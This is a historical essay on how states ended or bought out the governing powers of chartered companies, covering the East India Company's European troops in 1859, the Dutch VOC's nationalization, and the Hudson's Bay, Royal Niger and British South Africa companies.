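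In *White mutiny*, a thesis on the Company's Bengal European regiments, Stanley explains the protest partly through the men's working lives before and during their service. They were a community with customs quite different from those of the Queen's army, and they brought popular ideas about rights from Britain. This helps explain why a legal opinion did not settle the matter. The soldiers could accept that they had no case in court and still think that nobody should transfer them to a new employer without asking them.

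By July 1859 Palmerston was prime minister again. His Secretary of State for India, Sir Charles Wood, told the Commons that there had been "a certain degree of excitement" at two or three stations and some wider discontent. According to Hansard, he said the claim was "totally unfounded" and the men had forgotten the terms of their oath. He said one soldier had withdrawn his complaint after being shown the oath.

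Sir James Outram, a general who had commanded at Lucknow, took a different view in a minute of January 1860. He agreed that the soldiers had no legal right to a discharge, but he wrote that much of the public in India and England thought their moral claim almost irresistible, and that Palmerston himself had once treated it as obvious. Outram was arguing against the abolition of the Company's European regiments, so he had reason to be generous to them, but Palmerston's speech supports his account.

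The government eventually gave way and offered a discharge with free passage home, although Britain had barely finished reconquering India, and 10,116 men took it. A press report of 1860 in NCSE, an archive of Victorian periodicals, counted 13,884 European privates still in the Indian army, while a questioner in the Commons that May put the Company's remaining European troops at about 11,000. On those figures, between two-fifths and a half of the Company's European soldiers left rather than serve the Queen on the terms she offered. Army recruiters met them as they landed in Britain, according to an 1865 speech in Hansard, but only 2,809 joined up again.

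The protest also helped to end the separate European army in India. Supporters of a merger with the British Army argued that men who had mutinied over a bounty could not be trusted. Outram replied that the Queen's own regiments would have behaved the same way if treated as badly. Arthur Mills, who opposed the merger in the Commons, said it would add about £200,000 a year to India's costs, because regiments would have to travel out from Britain and back. According to Hansard, he also quoted Colonel Durand's warning that people in India believed whoever ran the army ran the state, and would take the change as a sign that the governor-general had lost power.

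Mills also complained that Wood asked the Council of India for its opinion only on 17 May 1860, after he and the Cabinet had already agreed on the measure. All the council's members opposed the merger. Wood went ahead anyway, less than two years after the council had replaced the directors, and the bill passed its third reading in the Commons on 7 August. This bears out Mill's prediction about the council.

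### Earlier mutinies by Company officers

European officers had defied the Company long before 1859. In 1766 some 200 of them in Bengal agreed to resign together after Robert Clive cut their field allowance. The Madras officers who mutinied in 1809 were much more dangerous than the privates of 1859, because they commanded the sepoys who made up most of the army. They also wanted to stay in the Company's service on better terms, so the authorities could not end the quarrel by sending them home.

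The soldiers in 1859 asked for a bounty or a discharge, not for the return of the Company. Few of them commanded anyone, and large numbers of the Queen's troops were already in India. The government could therefore let them go without risking its control of India, although doing so cost some money and weakened the army.

These episodes qualify the obedience reading of the superior-force condition, under which a body's own soldiers will change masters when the principal orders it. Many of the Company's European soldiers refused, even with their pay unchanged, though the Indian regiments of Madras and Bombay, which had far more men, stayed in service under the Crown. But soldiers who refuse a new master will not necessarily fight for the old one, and this may matter more than their refusal when removing a governing body.

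### Paying off the shareholders

The Company survived for another fifteen years, mainly to pay its dividend. The 1858 Act cut the number of directors to six in stages and left the Company only the books that recorded who owned its stock. India paid for keeping those books, and Indian taxpayers also paid nearly £10 million for the dividend between the transfer of power and the spring of 1874.

Parliament arranged the Company's end in the *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873*. The dividend would stop on 30 April 1874. Before then, the Secretary of State could offer shareholders government securities in exchange for it, and the Company had to open its books and follow his instructions. Some shareholders objected to the immediate transfer of the Security Fund, money set aside in 1833 towards buying out their stock, and the government accepted an amendment that met their main objection.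 In April 1873 Grant Duff, the under-secretary for India, promised to be "just and considerate" to the last representatives of "the great old East India Company", according to Hansard. The Company was dissolved in 1874.

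## The bankruptcy and nationalization of the Dutch East India Company, 1780 to 1799

War with Britain cut off the income of the Dutch East India Company (VOC) at the end of 1780, and for its last fifteen years the company depended on loans and guarantees from the Dutch provinces. In 1796 a revolutionary government dismissed the directors and gave their work to a state committee. French troops had occupied the country the year before, and the new government could hardly have sent an army to Asia to enforce its decision.

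### The charter of 1602 and the ruling families

The Dutch Republic was a federation of seven provinces, whose delegates met in the States General. Around 1600, several Dutch companies were competing for Asian spices while the Republic was at war with the king of Spain and Portugal. The States General wanted a single company strong enough to join that war, so it pushed the rivals to merge, according to the Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*. The charter of 20 March 1602 gave the merged company a 21-year monopoly on all Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and west of the Straits of Magellan.

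The charter let the Company build forts, appoint governors and judges, and keep armed forces. *The Rise of the Company-State*, a teaching website, traces these powers to a single article and notes that the English company's charter of 1600 gave no explicit right to wage war or conduct diplomacy. But *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009) shows that the States General also kept some control over the Company. The Company had to make treaties in the name of the States General and submit its appointments for approval. Its governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty to both the States General and the Company. The States General decided important matters on which the directors could not agree. In return, the state could not use the Company's ships, cannon or ammunition without the Company's consent.

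A central board of seventeen directors oversaw the Company's six regional chambers. In the province of Holland, the burgomasters of each chamber's city chose new directors from a list of three names. The families that governed these cities therefore controlled appointments to the Company, and the same men often held office in both. From 1749 the stadtholder, the Republic's hereditary governor, was also the Company's chief director and chose from the lists himself, though he left the daily work to a representative.

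Like the British Company's charter, the Dutch one expired unless the state renewed it. But Dutch towns and provinces mostly used the renewals to get a share in the Company. Haarlem and Leiden, for example, won seats in the Amsterdam chamber in return for supporting the renewal of 1642. The negotiations didn't touch on how the Company operated in Asia until late in the eighteenth century, and even then they produced little criticism. An expiry clause gives those who renew a body's powers a chance to restrain it, but the Dutch towns and provinces had more to gain by joining the Company.

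### How the Company ran out of money

The Company's Asian business lost money every year in the eighteenth century. Profits from selling Asian goods in the Netherlands covered the losses, but the reserves shrank, and the Company came to depend on its fleets getting home each year. It also took out short-term loans to send out one fleet before the previous one had returned. One of its main lenders was the Bank of Amsterdam, which the city owned and which worked much like a modern central bank. *Death of a Reserve Currency* (Quinn and Roberds, 2014) finds from the bank's ledgers that the Company was already in trouble before the war. In 1779 the Company repaid some of these loans more than a year late, and in 1780 it borrowed heavily again and repaid none of the new loans.

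War with Britain broke out in December 1780. The British seized Company possessions, the return fleets stopped sailing, and the Company could not hold any large auctions. Its creditors demanded their money. In February 1781 the Amsterdam chamber got permission from the province of Holland to suspend payment, which destroyed its remaining credit.

In 1782 the Company offered to turn its overdue debts into bonds guaranteed by Holland. To take part, creditors had to lend it a further sum equal to half of what they were owed. The Bank of Amsterdam agreed and lent another 2.5 million florins, each worth slightly more than an ordinary guilder. By the end of the year the Company owed the bank alone 7.7 million florins.

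Peace did not help much, because the treaty of 1784 opened trade in the Dutch East Indies to British merchants. In every year from 1780 to 1795, the Company spent more on fitting out ships than it earned from selling their cargoes. According to Quinn and Roberds, its total debt, including what it owed the bank, was 38 million guilders at the end of the war and 91 million by 1790, when 81 million was overdue. The personal website heltaher puts the final debt at more than 120 million guilders. That is a weak source for an important number, but the figure is plausible, since Holland guaranteed another 10 million in July 1790 and the losses continued. The state therefore probably took over between 91 million and a little more than 120 million.

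The state was already exposed to much of the Company's debt. The province of Holland had made or guaranteed three-quarters of the loans to the Company after 1780, according to the history of Holland's oversight committees in Thomassen's *Inventaris van de archieven van de Hollandse Staatscommissies* (1985). If the Company failed, Holland would have to pay many of its creditors anyway.

### Why the lenders gained so little control

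In May 1782 Holland took all the Company's goods and income as security, and in June it appointed a committee to check how the Company spent the money. Holland then tried to put its own people on the board. The directors resisted, and so did Zeeland, the second most important province in the Company, which feared that Holland would dominate it. After four years Holland got six extra directors in the Amsterdam chamber, who had to report to Holland as well. The States General approved them by the smallest possible majority, and Zeeland at first refused to cooperate.

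Holland and Zeeland agreed on a stronger committee in 1790, with four members from Holland and two from Zeeland. The directors had to consult it on all important business and show it any document it wanted. Utrecht objected that the Company would in effect become the property of two provinces. The States General overruled Utrecht, but added that the committee would dissolve once the Company had repaid the two provinces.

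Britain's Parliament had imposed new rules on the British East India Company in 1773 in return for one loan, while the Dutch provinces lent to theirs for eight years before they got a committee with comparable access. The provinces probably waited mainly because they could not afford to stop lending. A collapse would have left Holland liable for the guarantees and hurt the Bank of Amsterdam, which the Dutch Company had not paid for three years. Quinn and Roberds calculate that by 1784 the Bank's bad loans to the Company had made it insolvent under its existing policies. The provinces also had to agree among themselves, and the directors could count on one province to object.

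From late 1793 Holland paid only for what was needed to get returning cargoes to auction, and Zeeland could no longer pay its share at all. On Holland's orders, its members of the committee began planning how to put the Company's management in fewer hands, and how to save its trade and territories, which were the security for Holland's loans, if the Company collapsed. The state was thus preparing to take over the Company's business more than a year before the revolution.

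### The revolution and the state committee

In the winter of 1794 to 1795, a French army and a Dutch contingent under General Herman Willem Daendels crossed the frozen rivers that normally protected the Netherlands. In many cities, revolutionaries took over the government before the French arrived, according to doc.surf's *Batavian Republic*. The stadtholder, William V, fled to England on a fishing boat on 18 January 1795. The new state, the Batavian Republic, became France's ally that May and agreed to pay an indemnity of 100 million guilders and the upkeep of a French force.

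Within two weeks of William's flight, Holland's new representatives had replaced the province's members of the oversight committee. The leading newcomer was Guill. Titsingh, a large shareholder who had long campaigned for reform. He thought the old directors useless, and in March his committee told the Amsterdam chamber, "If writing could have saved the Company, how rich it would be". But he blamed the debts entirely on the war with Britain and wanted to preserve the Company.

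Holland's representatives wanted to abolish the Company and were only asking how to do it. In June they rejected Titsingh's report, added six members to his committee and ordered a plan for removing the directors immediately. On 17 September Holland put the plan to the States General and announced that it would give the Company no more money until the other provinces accepted it. According to Thomassen, the other provinces had many objections, but a majority agreed. A decree of 24 December dismissed the directors from 1 March 1796.

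By withholding money, Holland put pressure on the other provinces as much as on the Company. The other provinces had been able to delay reform for thirteen years while Holland kept paying. Once Holland stopped, they had to accept the plan or find the money themselves, and Zeeland was already too poor to pay its own share. The directors had to accept the plan too, because the Company could not operate without public support.

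Force mattered indirectly, because the French invasion helped to overthrow the families that had supplied the directors and protected them in the provincial assemblies. Without the invasion, Holland might have gone on lending for longer or settled for a weaker reform. But nobody had to defeat the Company's troops, and the government that removed the directors was in no position to try. It owed France a huge sum, had foreign soldiers on its territory and was at war with the strongest navy in the world. This is good evidence against the battle reading of the superior-force condition. It supports the supply reading, though Holland's money gave it little power over the Company until it was willing to let the Company fail.

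The new committee had 21 members according to the Nationaal Archief, but 28 according to Colenbrander's *Inventaris van de archieven van het Comité tot de Zaken*. The higher figure matches Colenbrander's list of the committee's departments. The committee answered to the National Assembly, the Republic's new parliament. It dismissed many of the Company's employees in the Netherlands and, for lack of money, sent no ships of its own to Asia at first. Instead it hired a Danish firm's ships, which could sail under a neutral flag.

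The government kept the Company's charter in force for a few more years, then let it lapse at the end of 1799. (Sources disagree on the date, and the Nationaal Archief gives both 1 January and 31 December 1800.) Officials kept following the Company's old rules because they had no new ones. It took until November 1802 for the government to set up a commission to decide how to govern and trade with its Asian possessions, according to van Rinsum.

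### What the state, the creditors and the shareholders got

The state received a trading business that had lost money for years, a very large debt and whatever territory the British had not taken, but on Java it also acquired the core of a colony. In *De VOC als voorloper van de koloniale staat*, Gaastra sees a deep divide between the Company's period and the nineteenth century, partly because the state did not hold supreme authority over the Asian possessions before 1800.

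Creditors with a guarantee from Holland did better than the Company's finances would have allowed. The constitution of 1798 made every province's debts and obligations national, which should have included Holland's guarantees. This created a national debt of roughly 500 million guilders, according to De Tijdspiegel (1912). The protection lasted until 1810, when France annexed the country and the government cut interest payments on the national debt to a third of their previous level.

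The shareholders probably got little or nothing. Their capital was 6.4 million guilders, and by 1790 the Company owed about fourteen times as much, so their shares had no value left for the state to buy. They had nothing to offer like the British Company's shareholders, who bargained for their dividend in 1833 while their company still had a business to give up. The Dutch shareholders had also never had much say in running the Company, because the cities chose its directors.

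### The Kew letters

On 7 February 1795, less than three weeks after his escape, William V wrote from Kew, near London, to the men in charge of the Company's overseas possessions and told them to admit British forces. The British government had asked him to write, citing a treaty of mutual defence. A governor who received this letter had to choose between the exiled stadtholder, who had also been the Company's chief director, and a new government at home that depended on France. The governor's oath to the States General and the Company did not clearly settle the question, because the States General still met, but under revolutionary control.

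The governor at the Cape of Good Hope refused to let the British in and rejected their offer of protection "in the most peremptory Terms", according to a dispatch in The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper. British troops then drove the Dutch from Wynberg, and the colony surrendered on 16 September, according to another Gazette dispatch. The British casualty return for the attack, also in The Gazette, lists one man killed and 17 wounded.

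Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula, came much closer to doing as William had asked. In August a British shot fell well short of a Dutch ship there, and the Dutch captain hauled down his flag because coming under fire had been enough to preserve his honour. The troops ashore fired a few half-hearted shots and surrendered the same day without casualties, according to More than Nelson's *The Navy at the Capture of Malacca*. The Dutch also lost their posts on India's Malabar coast in 1795 and Ceylon in 1796. Britain soon held more than half of the Company's territory in Asia.

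The letters probably made some of these conquests easier, but William's authority alone was not enough to transfer a colony, and the letters do not explain which posts changed hands. Officials at the Cape refused to comply and those at Malacca barely resisted, but the British took both posts because they had ships and soldiers there.

Java stayed Dutch, and its officials recognised the Batavian Republic, although they disliked its politics and blocked anyone who proposed liberal reforms. The archive that Colenbrander catalogued shows that they began reporting to a new body almost as a matter of routine. The governor-general and his council in Batavia, now Jakarta, had always reported to the seventeen directors. In the volume of their letters from March 1796 to February 1797, some are addressed to the directors and some to the new committee. The next volume, which begins in March 1797, contains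 only letters to the committee.

The committee asked little of Java's officials, so their loyalty supports the obedience reading less than it seems to. It left the same men in office, and its ordinary letters to Asia over four years fill one volume, while its correspondence in Europe fills four. Accepting William's letters would have put British troops in Batavia, so loyalty to the committee was also the choice that best protected the officials' positions. Nobody knows whether they would have obeyed an order to give up their posts.

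Java's government was not thoroughly reformed until General Daendels, who had marched into the Netherlands with the French in 1795, became the island's governor-general. Britain took Java in 1811.

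## Buying out chartered companies, from Rupert's Land in 1869 to Southern Rhodesia in 1923

The Dutch state had taken over a company whose shares were worthless, but later governments bought out companies that still had something to sell. Canada paid the Hudson's Bay Company £300,000 in 1870 for its rights over much of what is now western and northern Canada. Britain agreed in 1899 to pay the Royal Niger Company £865,000, and in 1923 it paid the British South Africa Company £3.75 million. Each company stopped governing but stayed in business and kept a claim on the land or minerals of the territory it had ruled.

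### The Hudson's Bay Company

Charles II chartered the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670. He gave it the sole right to trade through Hudson Strait. He also made it owner of the surrounding country, which he named Rupert's Land, and gave it powers to govern there. Two centuries later the Company had forts, courts and magistrates in Rupert's Land but no army.

Canada became a self-governing federation in July 1867, and by December its Parliament was asking the Queen for the territory. It argued that settlement, mining and trade across to the Pacific needed a stable government. It also promised to respect the legal rights of any company there, so it was offering to bargain from the start. British ministers replied that, while the Company's charter stood, they could not hand over the powers of government without an Act of the British Parliament.

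The UK Parliament's *Rupert's Land Act, 1868* allowed but did not require the Company to surrender its rights to the Queen, on terms both sides accepted. Once the Queen accepted the surrender, the Company's rights of government would be "absolutely extinguished", though it could go on trading. The Act referred to the rights the charter had "granted or purported to" grant, which allowed Parliament to buy them out without admitting they were valid. It also ruled out any charge on British public funds.

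Two Canadian ministers, George-Étienne Cartier and William McDougall, negotiated in London with Sir Stafford Northcote, the Company's governor, through the Colonial Office. They settled the main terms in March 1869. The full deed of surrender appears in the schedule to the Privy Council's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory Order (UK)*. Canada would pay £300,000, and Britain would guarantee a loan of that amount. The Company kept its trading posts and could choose blocks of land around them, up to 50,000 acres in all. For fifty years it could also claim one-twentieth of any land that Canada laid out for settlement in the "fertile belt", which ran from Lake Winnipeg to the Rocky Mountains. Canada could not put any special tax on the Company's land or trade.

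The Company's share of the fertile belt eventually came to about seven million acres and was probably worth far more than the cash. It also gave the Company a reason to want the new government to succeed, since every settler who arrived made the remaining land more valuable. The Company bargained well over details too. In March 1869 it accepted ten acres around Upper Fort Garry, its headquarters on the Red River, but by July the Canadian government had agreed to 500 acres there, in what became central Winnipeg.

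The deed made Canada, not the Company, responsible for any claims by Indigenous peoples to compensation for the land. Canada was therefore paying the Company for land while accepting that it might have to pay others for it too. John A. Macdonald, the Canadian prime minister, told Parliament in 1870 that the Company had owned all the land outright under the charter. The historian Ged Martin, in *How much did Canada 'pay' First Nations for the prairies?*, traces this claim to the idea that the British acquired title to Indigenous land simply by setting foot in North America.

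### Resistance at Red River

About 12,000 people lived in the Red River settlement, around Upper Fort Garry. Most were Métis, people of mixed Indigenous and European descent. Nobody from the settlement took part in the negotiations in London, and Canadian surveyors began measuring the land before the transfer. Many Métis families had no written title to their farms and feared losing them.

In October 1869 a group led by Louis Riel stopped the survey. In early November his followers turned back McDougall, who had helped negotiate the purchase and was on his way to govern the territory. They also occupied Upper Fort Garry, the Company's headquarters there, and still held it when the Company sealed the deed of surrender on 19 November.

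Macdonald refused to take over the territory until Britain and the Company could hand it over peacefully. The Company had no troops to retake the fort, and Canada could not easily send any before spring. Riel formed a provisional government, which sent delegates to Ottawa. The resulting Manitoba Act made the settlement and the land around it a province with its own legislature, protected the French language and Catholic schools, and set aside 1.4 million acres for the children of Métis families.

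The disturbance delayed the transfer until 15 July 1870, when the Manitoba Act also took effect, according to the Manitoba Museum. Britain and Canada still sent about 1,200 soldiers west that summer, and Riel fled as they reached the fort in August.

The £300,000 bought the consent of shareholders in London, who could not stop Canada's officials at the Red River. Canada had paid nothing to the people who could, so it had to make a second bargain with them. Because of delays and speculation, many Métis never got the land that this bargain had promised them.

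### Why Britain revoked the Niger charter

The Royal Niger Company did have soldiers. It received its charter in July 1886 and claimed about half a million square miles in what is now Nigeria, with an estimated 30 million people. Its constabulary helped it conquer the emirates of Nupe and Ilorin. The charter let the company collect customs duties to pay for government, but explicitly did not authorise a trade monopoly.

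In Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Consolidated Fund*, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, gives the government's reasons for ending the charter in 1899. One reason was that the Company had harmed people outside its territory. The traders of Brass, on the coast, had long carried British goods inland and brought African produce back, until the Company's new customs border cut them off. In 1895 they attacked the Company's base at Akassa, and many people died in the fighting. British and French merchants also complained that the Company's licences and port rules kept them off the river. Hicks Beach thought the rules were legal but agreed they shut out competitors.

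He called the rivalry with France the real justification. French expeditions had been pushing towards the Niger, and the Company's officers would judge any dispute with them by its effect on the Company's trade. A mistake could have started a war. The government had therefore handled relations with France itself and sent a new force, the West African Frontier Force, to hold the border. This left two administrations in the same territory, with the Crown dealing with the French and the Company with the Africans.

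On 15 June 1899 Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, proposed ending the charter, and the government and the Company agreed on terms by 30 June, according to *Europe and Africa*. Britain and France had by then settled the border by treaty, so the immediate danger had passed when ministers removed the Company. They could do so easily because the Crown already had its own troops in the Company's territory.

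The Royal Niger Company's charter ended on 1 January 1900. The Crown divided the Company's constabulary between the West African Frontier Force's regiments in Northern and Southern Nigeria, and bought the Company's barracks and much of its war material. The men joined an established force whose officers already knew the country, which must have made the transfer easier than the one in India after 1858.

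### What the £865,000 paid for

Hicks Beach divided the payment into four parts.

- £300,000 to redeem a debt of £250,000, which carried 5% interest and which the government could repay early only at a 20% premium. It stood for money spent before 1886 on acquiring political rights in the region, and Hansard records that it was a charge on the territory's revenues and not on the Company's own assets.
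- £300,000 for what the Company had spent on government beyond its income from customs.
- £150,000 for land and mineral rights and for the disruption to its business.
- £115,000 for buildings, boats, stores and equipment.

The Company kept its trading stations and wharves. It was also entitled, for 99 years, to half of any royalty the government charged on minerals from a large part of Northern Nigeria. Nobody had yet mined there successfully, but tin later made the right valuable.

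The second item caused the most trouble. Hicks Beach said the Company had expected to govern permanently and had therefore spent its trading profits on developing the country. He argued that if it had known Britain would remove it after thirteen years, it would have spent only what its trade required. He thought it would be "an act of gross injustice" to take the results without paying.

John Dillon, an Irish nationalist, tried to cut the total to £400,000. In Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Bill*, he pointed out that over eleven years the Company's government had lost £300,000 while its trading side had made £500,000. He called the deficit bogus, because both sides belonged to one business and the rules the Company made as a government had produced its trading profits. Other traders paid £1,335 in export duties in 1887 and nothing in 1897, because the Company had driven them all out.

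This is a strong objection to the second item. Dillon was less fair about the Company's capital. He counted only about £160,000 of it as real, because the Company had issued the rest of its shares without receiving cash. But it had exchanged many of those shares for rival firms' assets, which had some value.

Henry Labouchere, another critic, noted that the Company's shares had risen from about £10 to about £20 since July 1897, while the government was considering buying it out. The rise suggests a generous price, though the Company's annual trading profit had also grown, from £68,000 in 1897 to £94,000 in 1898.

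Members could not judge the figures well, because ministers had agreed on them with the Company first and presented them as a whole. Britain borrowed most of the money. Hicks Beach intended the whole sum to become a debt of the Nigerian territories, whose people would have paid to end a government none of them had chosen.

### The British South Africa Company and its charter

Cecil Rhodes, who had made a fortune in diamonds, obtained a charter for the British South Africa Company in October 1889. The Privy Council's *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919), a judgment in a later land dispute, quotes the Colonial Secretary's reasons for granting it. Rhodes and his partners could have formed an ordinary company without government permission, but the Colonial Secretary thought a charter would give the government more control over what they did and help it avoid a war.

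The charter also allowed the Crown to cancel the parts that dealt with government after twenty-five years, and every ten years after that, while leaving the business alone. Unlike the East India Company, this company would keep its powers unless the Crown acted. This was a weaker check, because a busy or undecided government could let the date pass.

In 1890 the Company sent settlers and police into Mashonaland, in what is now Zimbabwe. In 1893 it went to war with Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, whom the British called the Matabele. Lobengula fled and died, and in 1894 the Crown left the Company to govern the whole country. Ministers did not want to pay for running a colony, but they kept a right to approve the Company's senior appointments.

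### The Jameson Raid

The South African Republic, or Transvaal, was an independent Boer state south of the Company's territory. Its goldfields had drawn thousands of foreigners, many of them British, to Johannesburg, and the Boers gave them very few political rights. Rhodes, who was also prime minister of the Cape Colony, secretly planned to use the Company's police to support an uprising there.

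The British government had put those police in a good position to do it. In 1895 it agreed to hand much of the Bechuanaland Protectorate, now Botswana, to the Company, which would then guard the border. According to a dispatch in The Gazette, this made the Crown's border police unnecessary. The Company moved its men to the Transvaal frontier, and some of the disbanded border police joined them.

Leander Starr Jameson, the Company's administrator, crossed the frontier on 29 December 1895 with about 500 men. Another extract from the dispatch in The Gazette gives the official account of London's reaction. That same day, someone suggested to Joseph Chamberlain, the Colonial Secretary, that the Company's police might be used to bring on a crisis in Johannesburg. Chamberlain found the idea "almost incredible" but telegraphed a warning to the High Commissioner, the Crown's senior official in South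 Africa. By then Jameson had left. British officials sent a messenger ordering him to turn back, but he ignored the order. The rising in Johannesburg failed, and the Boers surrounded Jameson's force, which surrendered on 2 January.

The dispatch was Chamberlain's own defence, and historians still argue about how much he knew of the plan. It is clearer that the men, British subjects serving a company that held its powers from the Crown, followed their commander into a foreign state after the Crown had ordered them to stop. Some later said that Jameson's officers had told them the government approved. Whether or not that is true, the Crown could not control them when it urgently needed to, because their orders came through the Company.

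### The Crown takes command of the police

Chamberlain told the Commons on 17 March 1896 that the police would from then on be "in the hands of the Imperial Government", according to Hansard. He put Sir Richard Martin in command. Ten days later, Hansard records, he said the change would apply both north and south of the Zambezi. A proclamation reproduced by Botswana Laws placed all the Company's military and police forces under the "direct control and authority" of the High Commissioner.

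An Order in Council of 1898, printed in The Gazette, made the arrangement permanent. The Secretary of State appointed the commander and his officers, and Parliament paid the commander's salary, but the Company still paid most of the cost of the force. In 1905, according to The Gazette, the Crown allowed the commander to serve also as Resident Commissioner, the official who watched the Company's government on the Crown's behalf.

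The Company governed for another twenty-seven years without commanding its police. It made regulations, collected taxes and sold land, but it could not have repeated the raid or used the police to resist removal. No earlier company had been in this position for so long, and the East India Company had lost its army and its government at the same time.

The Company's police did not resist the change, but this is weak evidence that such forces will usually accept a new commander. Many of the men who might have objected had surrendered to the Boers, and their leaders were facing trial in London. Days after Chamberlain's announcement, the Ndebele rose against the Company, which had left the country thinly guarded when it sent its police to the Transvaal. The settlers needed British troops to survive, so they could not argue about who should command the police.

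The Crown could also get information from its own officer on the spot. Martin investigated the causes of the rising, and in 1898 members of the Commons quoted his report, which criticised the Company for seizing cattle and using forced labour. According to Hansard, his findings on labour were the most serious part. In response, the government left the charter in place but gave the settlers elected seats on a new legislative council and required audits of the Company's public accounts.

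### The ruling of 1918

The settlers used their council to challenge the Company. From 1902 they questioned whether it owned the "unalienated land", the land it had not yet granted to anyone. This was most of the country, and the Company's directors had told shareholders that it was their main asset. In April 1914 the council resolved that the land was public property. London referred the question to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, which acted as the highest court for the colonies. The Company's first twenty-five years ended while the case was pending, and the Crown let it govern for another ten.

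In July 1918 the judges of the Privy Council rejected the Company's claim to own the land. The Company relied partly on a concession it had bought from Eduard Lippert, a German financier, who had bought it from Lobengula. The judges found that the concession had only let Lippert allot land in Lobengula's name and had not given him any land himself. They also held that the Company could not claim the land by conquest, because a British company that conquers territory does so on behalf of the Crown. Parliament had asserted much the same about the East India Company in 1773 and then dropped the question.

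The judges also rejected the African population's claim to the land. Lawyers paid by sympathisers in Britain had argued that the country's people owned the land before the Company or the Crown arrived and had never given it up. The judges answered that it was unclear what rights Lobengula's subjects had held, and that the Crown had in any case extinguished those rights by setting up a system of white settlement. This reasoning is hard to defend, since it treats the taking of the land as proof that the taking was lawful.

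The Company did much better on money. The judges compared it to an agent who manages an estate and can normally expect the owner to repay him if he has to spend his own money to do what the owner asked. The Crown had asked the Company to govern, everybody knew that this would cost more than it brought in, and no agreement said that the Company must bear the loss. The Crown could end the Company's rule under the expiry clause, but it would therefore have to make sure that the Company recovered whatever it had properly spent.

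The judges regretted that nobody had dealt with this in 1894, when a single sentence would have been enough and the country's value was still unknown. The Spectator (1918) called the judgment a model of good law and good sense. Lord Buxton, a former Governor-General of South Africa, complained that it had left the result "very obscure", according to Hansard (1923). His complaint was reasonable, because the judges had established that the Company was owed money but not how much, when it should be paid or by whom.

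### From the ruling to the settlement of 1923

The ruling changed what the Company wanted. *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* (2022), a study of its directors' papers and the London financial press, quotes a secret memorandum from April 1918, three months before the judgment. The directors had long believed that it was in the Company's interest to govern for as long as possible, so that no unfriendly government could interfere with its business or seize its property. They had accepted heavy costs for this, and in nearly thirty years the Company had never paid a dividend.

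Without the land, the Company had much less reason to bear those costs. Within months several directors wanted to give up governing, and in 1919 they told shareholders that they would not try to prolong it. The Company claimed almost £8 million for its past deficits. A commission under Lord Cave, which the British government appointed in July 1919, examined the claim (Hansard 1919). It checked, for example, whether the Company had sold land too cheaply, so that the public would not have to make up the difference. In January 1921 it awarded the Company £4,435,225.

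The award carried no interest, and the Company would get nothing until its rule ended, so each additional year in office made the award worth less. The directors were furious about the amount, but they now had a strong reason to leave quickly.

They also needed to know that the next government would let them keep their mineral rights. They negotiated openly with the Colonial Office and secretly with South Africa, which wanted to absorb the country. South Africa offered £6,215,000 for the land and railways if Southern Rhodesia joined it, and would have let the Company keep those rights. The directors urged shareholders to support the plan. But on 27 October 1922 Southern Rhodesia's almost entirely white electorate voted for self-government, by 8,774 to 5,989.

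The Company did not resist the result. In February 1923 the British government offered it £3.75 million in place of the Cave award, payable as soon as company rule ended. The government also recognised the Company's ownership of all minerals in Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, and had already promised special protection for the Company's mineral rights in the south. The shareholders complained but accepted. Britain paid on 1 October 1923, the day Southern Rhodesia became self-governing, and took over Northern Rhodesia the following April.

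According to Hansard (1923), Southern Rhodesia paid £2 million of the £3.75 million with borrowed money, and Britain paid the rest. Britain also gave up its claim to any of the £1.95 million it had advanced to the Company during the First World War, though officials had never worked out how much of that it could have recovered. The Company also received half the net revenue from unalienated land in Northern Rhodesia for forty years.

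Investors did not share Buxton's view that the Company had been "cut to the bone". Its share price doubled in the year after it stopped governing, and in June 1924 it announced its first dividend. Copper mining in Northern Rhodesia later made its mineral rights very profitable.

### The three payments compared

| | Hudson's Bay Company | Royal Niger Company | British South Africa Company |
|---|---|---|---|
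| Cash price | £300,000 | £865,000 | £3.75 million |
| What the payer got | Government and most of the land | Government, land and mineral rights, equipment, release from a debt | Unalienated land and public works in Southern Rhodesia, and an end to the claim for past deficits |
| Who bore the cost | Canada, with a British loan guarantee | Britain at first, with the debt meant to fall on Nigeria | Southern Rhodesia £2 million, Britain the rest |
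| What the company kept | Posts, land around them, a twentieth of the fertile belt | Trading stations, half the mineral royalties in part of Northern Nigeria for 99 years | Mineral rights in both Rhodesias, estates, half the north's net land revenue for 40 years |

Parliament could have abolished the governing powers of all three companies by statute. It paid because British politicians respected charters and property, and because a company that felt cheated could cause trouble through its shareholders, lawyers and friends in Parliament. The prices are not evidence that the companies could have held out by force. The Hudson's Bay Company had no army, and the Crown had its own troops on the Niger and had commanded the police in Rhodesia since 1896.

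### Should a body be paid for losing power?

Compensation is practical because it turns people who might obstruct a removal into people who want it. The British South Africa Company is the best example, since its directors went from defending their rule to being impatient to end it. Parliament had got a similar result from the East India Company's shareholders by guaranteeing their dividend. The Rhodesian settlement cost £3.75 million, less than half of what the Company had first claimed, and required no fighting.

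But it took more than money to change the directors' minds. They lost the land in court first, and after that governing was mostly an expense. The terms of payment then made delay costly, and the promise to protect their minerals removed their main reason for staying. If the judges had ruled that the Company owned the land, £3.75 million would probably have been far too little.

Hicks Beach's argument about investment deserves more weight than his critics gave it. A body that expects to lose everything on removal has little reason to build roads or courts that will outlast it, and may try to extract as much as it can while it governs. A promise to repay useful spending reduces that danger, but a body that can recover its losses has less reason to control them. The Cave commission dealt with this by examining the accounts and refusing about half the claim. On the Niger, officials had reviewed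 the accounts each year but settled the price directly with the Company in about two weeks.

The main argument against paying the companies concerns how they acquired what they sold. Gavin Clark, a Scottish member of the Commons, complained in 1899 that Britain was going to "buy back what was given for nothing". Dillon said the Niger Company's treaties recorded no payment to the chiefs who signed away their territory. Some of the later treaties did promise the chiefs annual payments. In Rhodesia the Company had taken the country by war, and the judgment that entitled it to repayment also held that the people it had conquered had no claim to their land.

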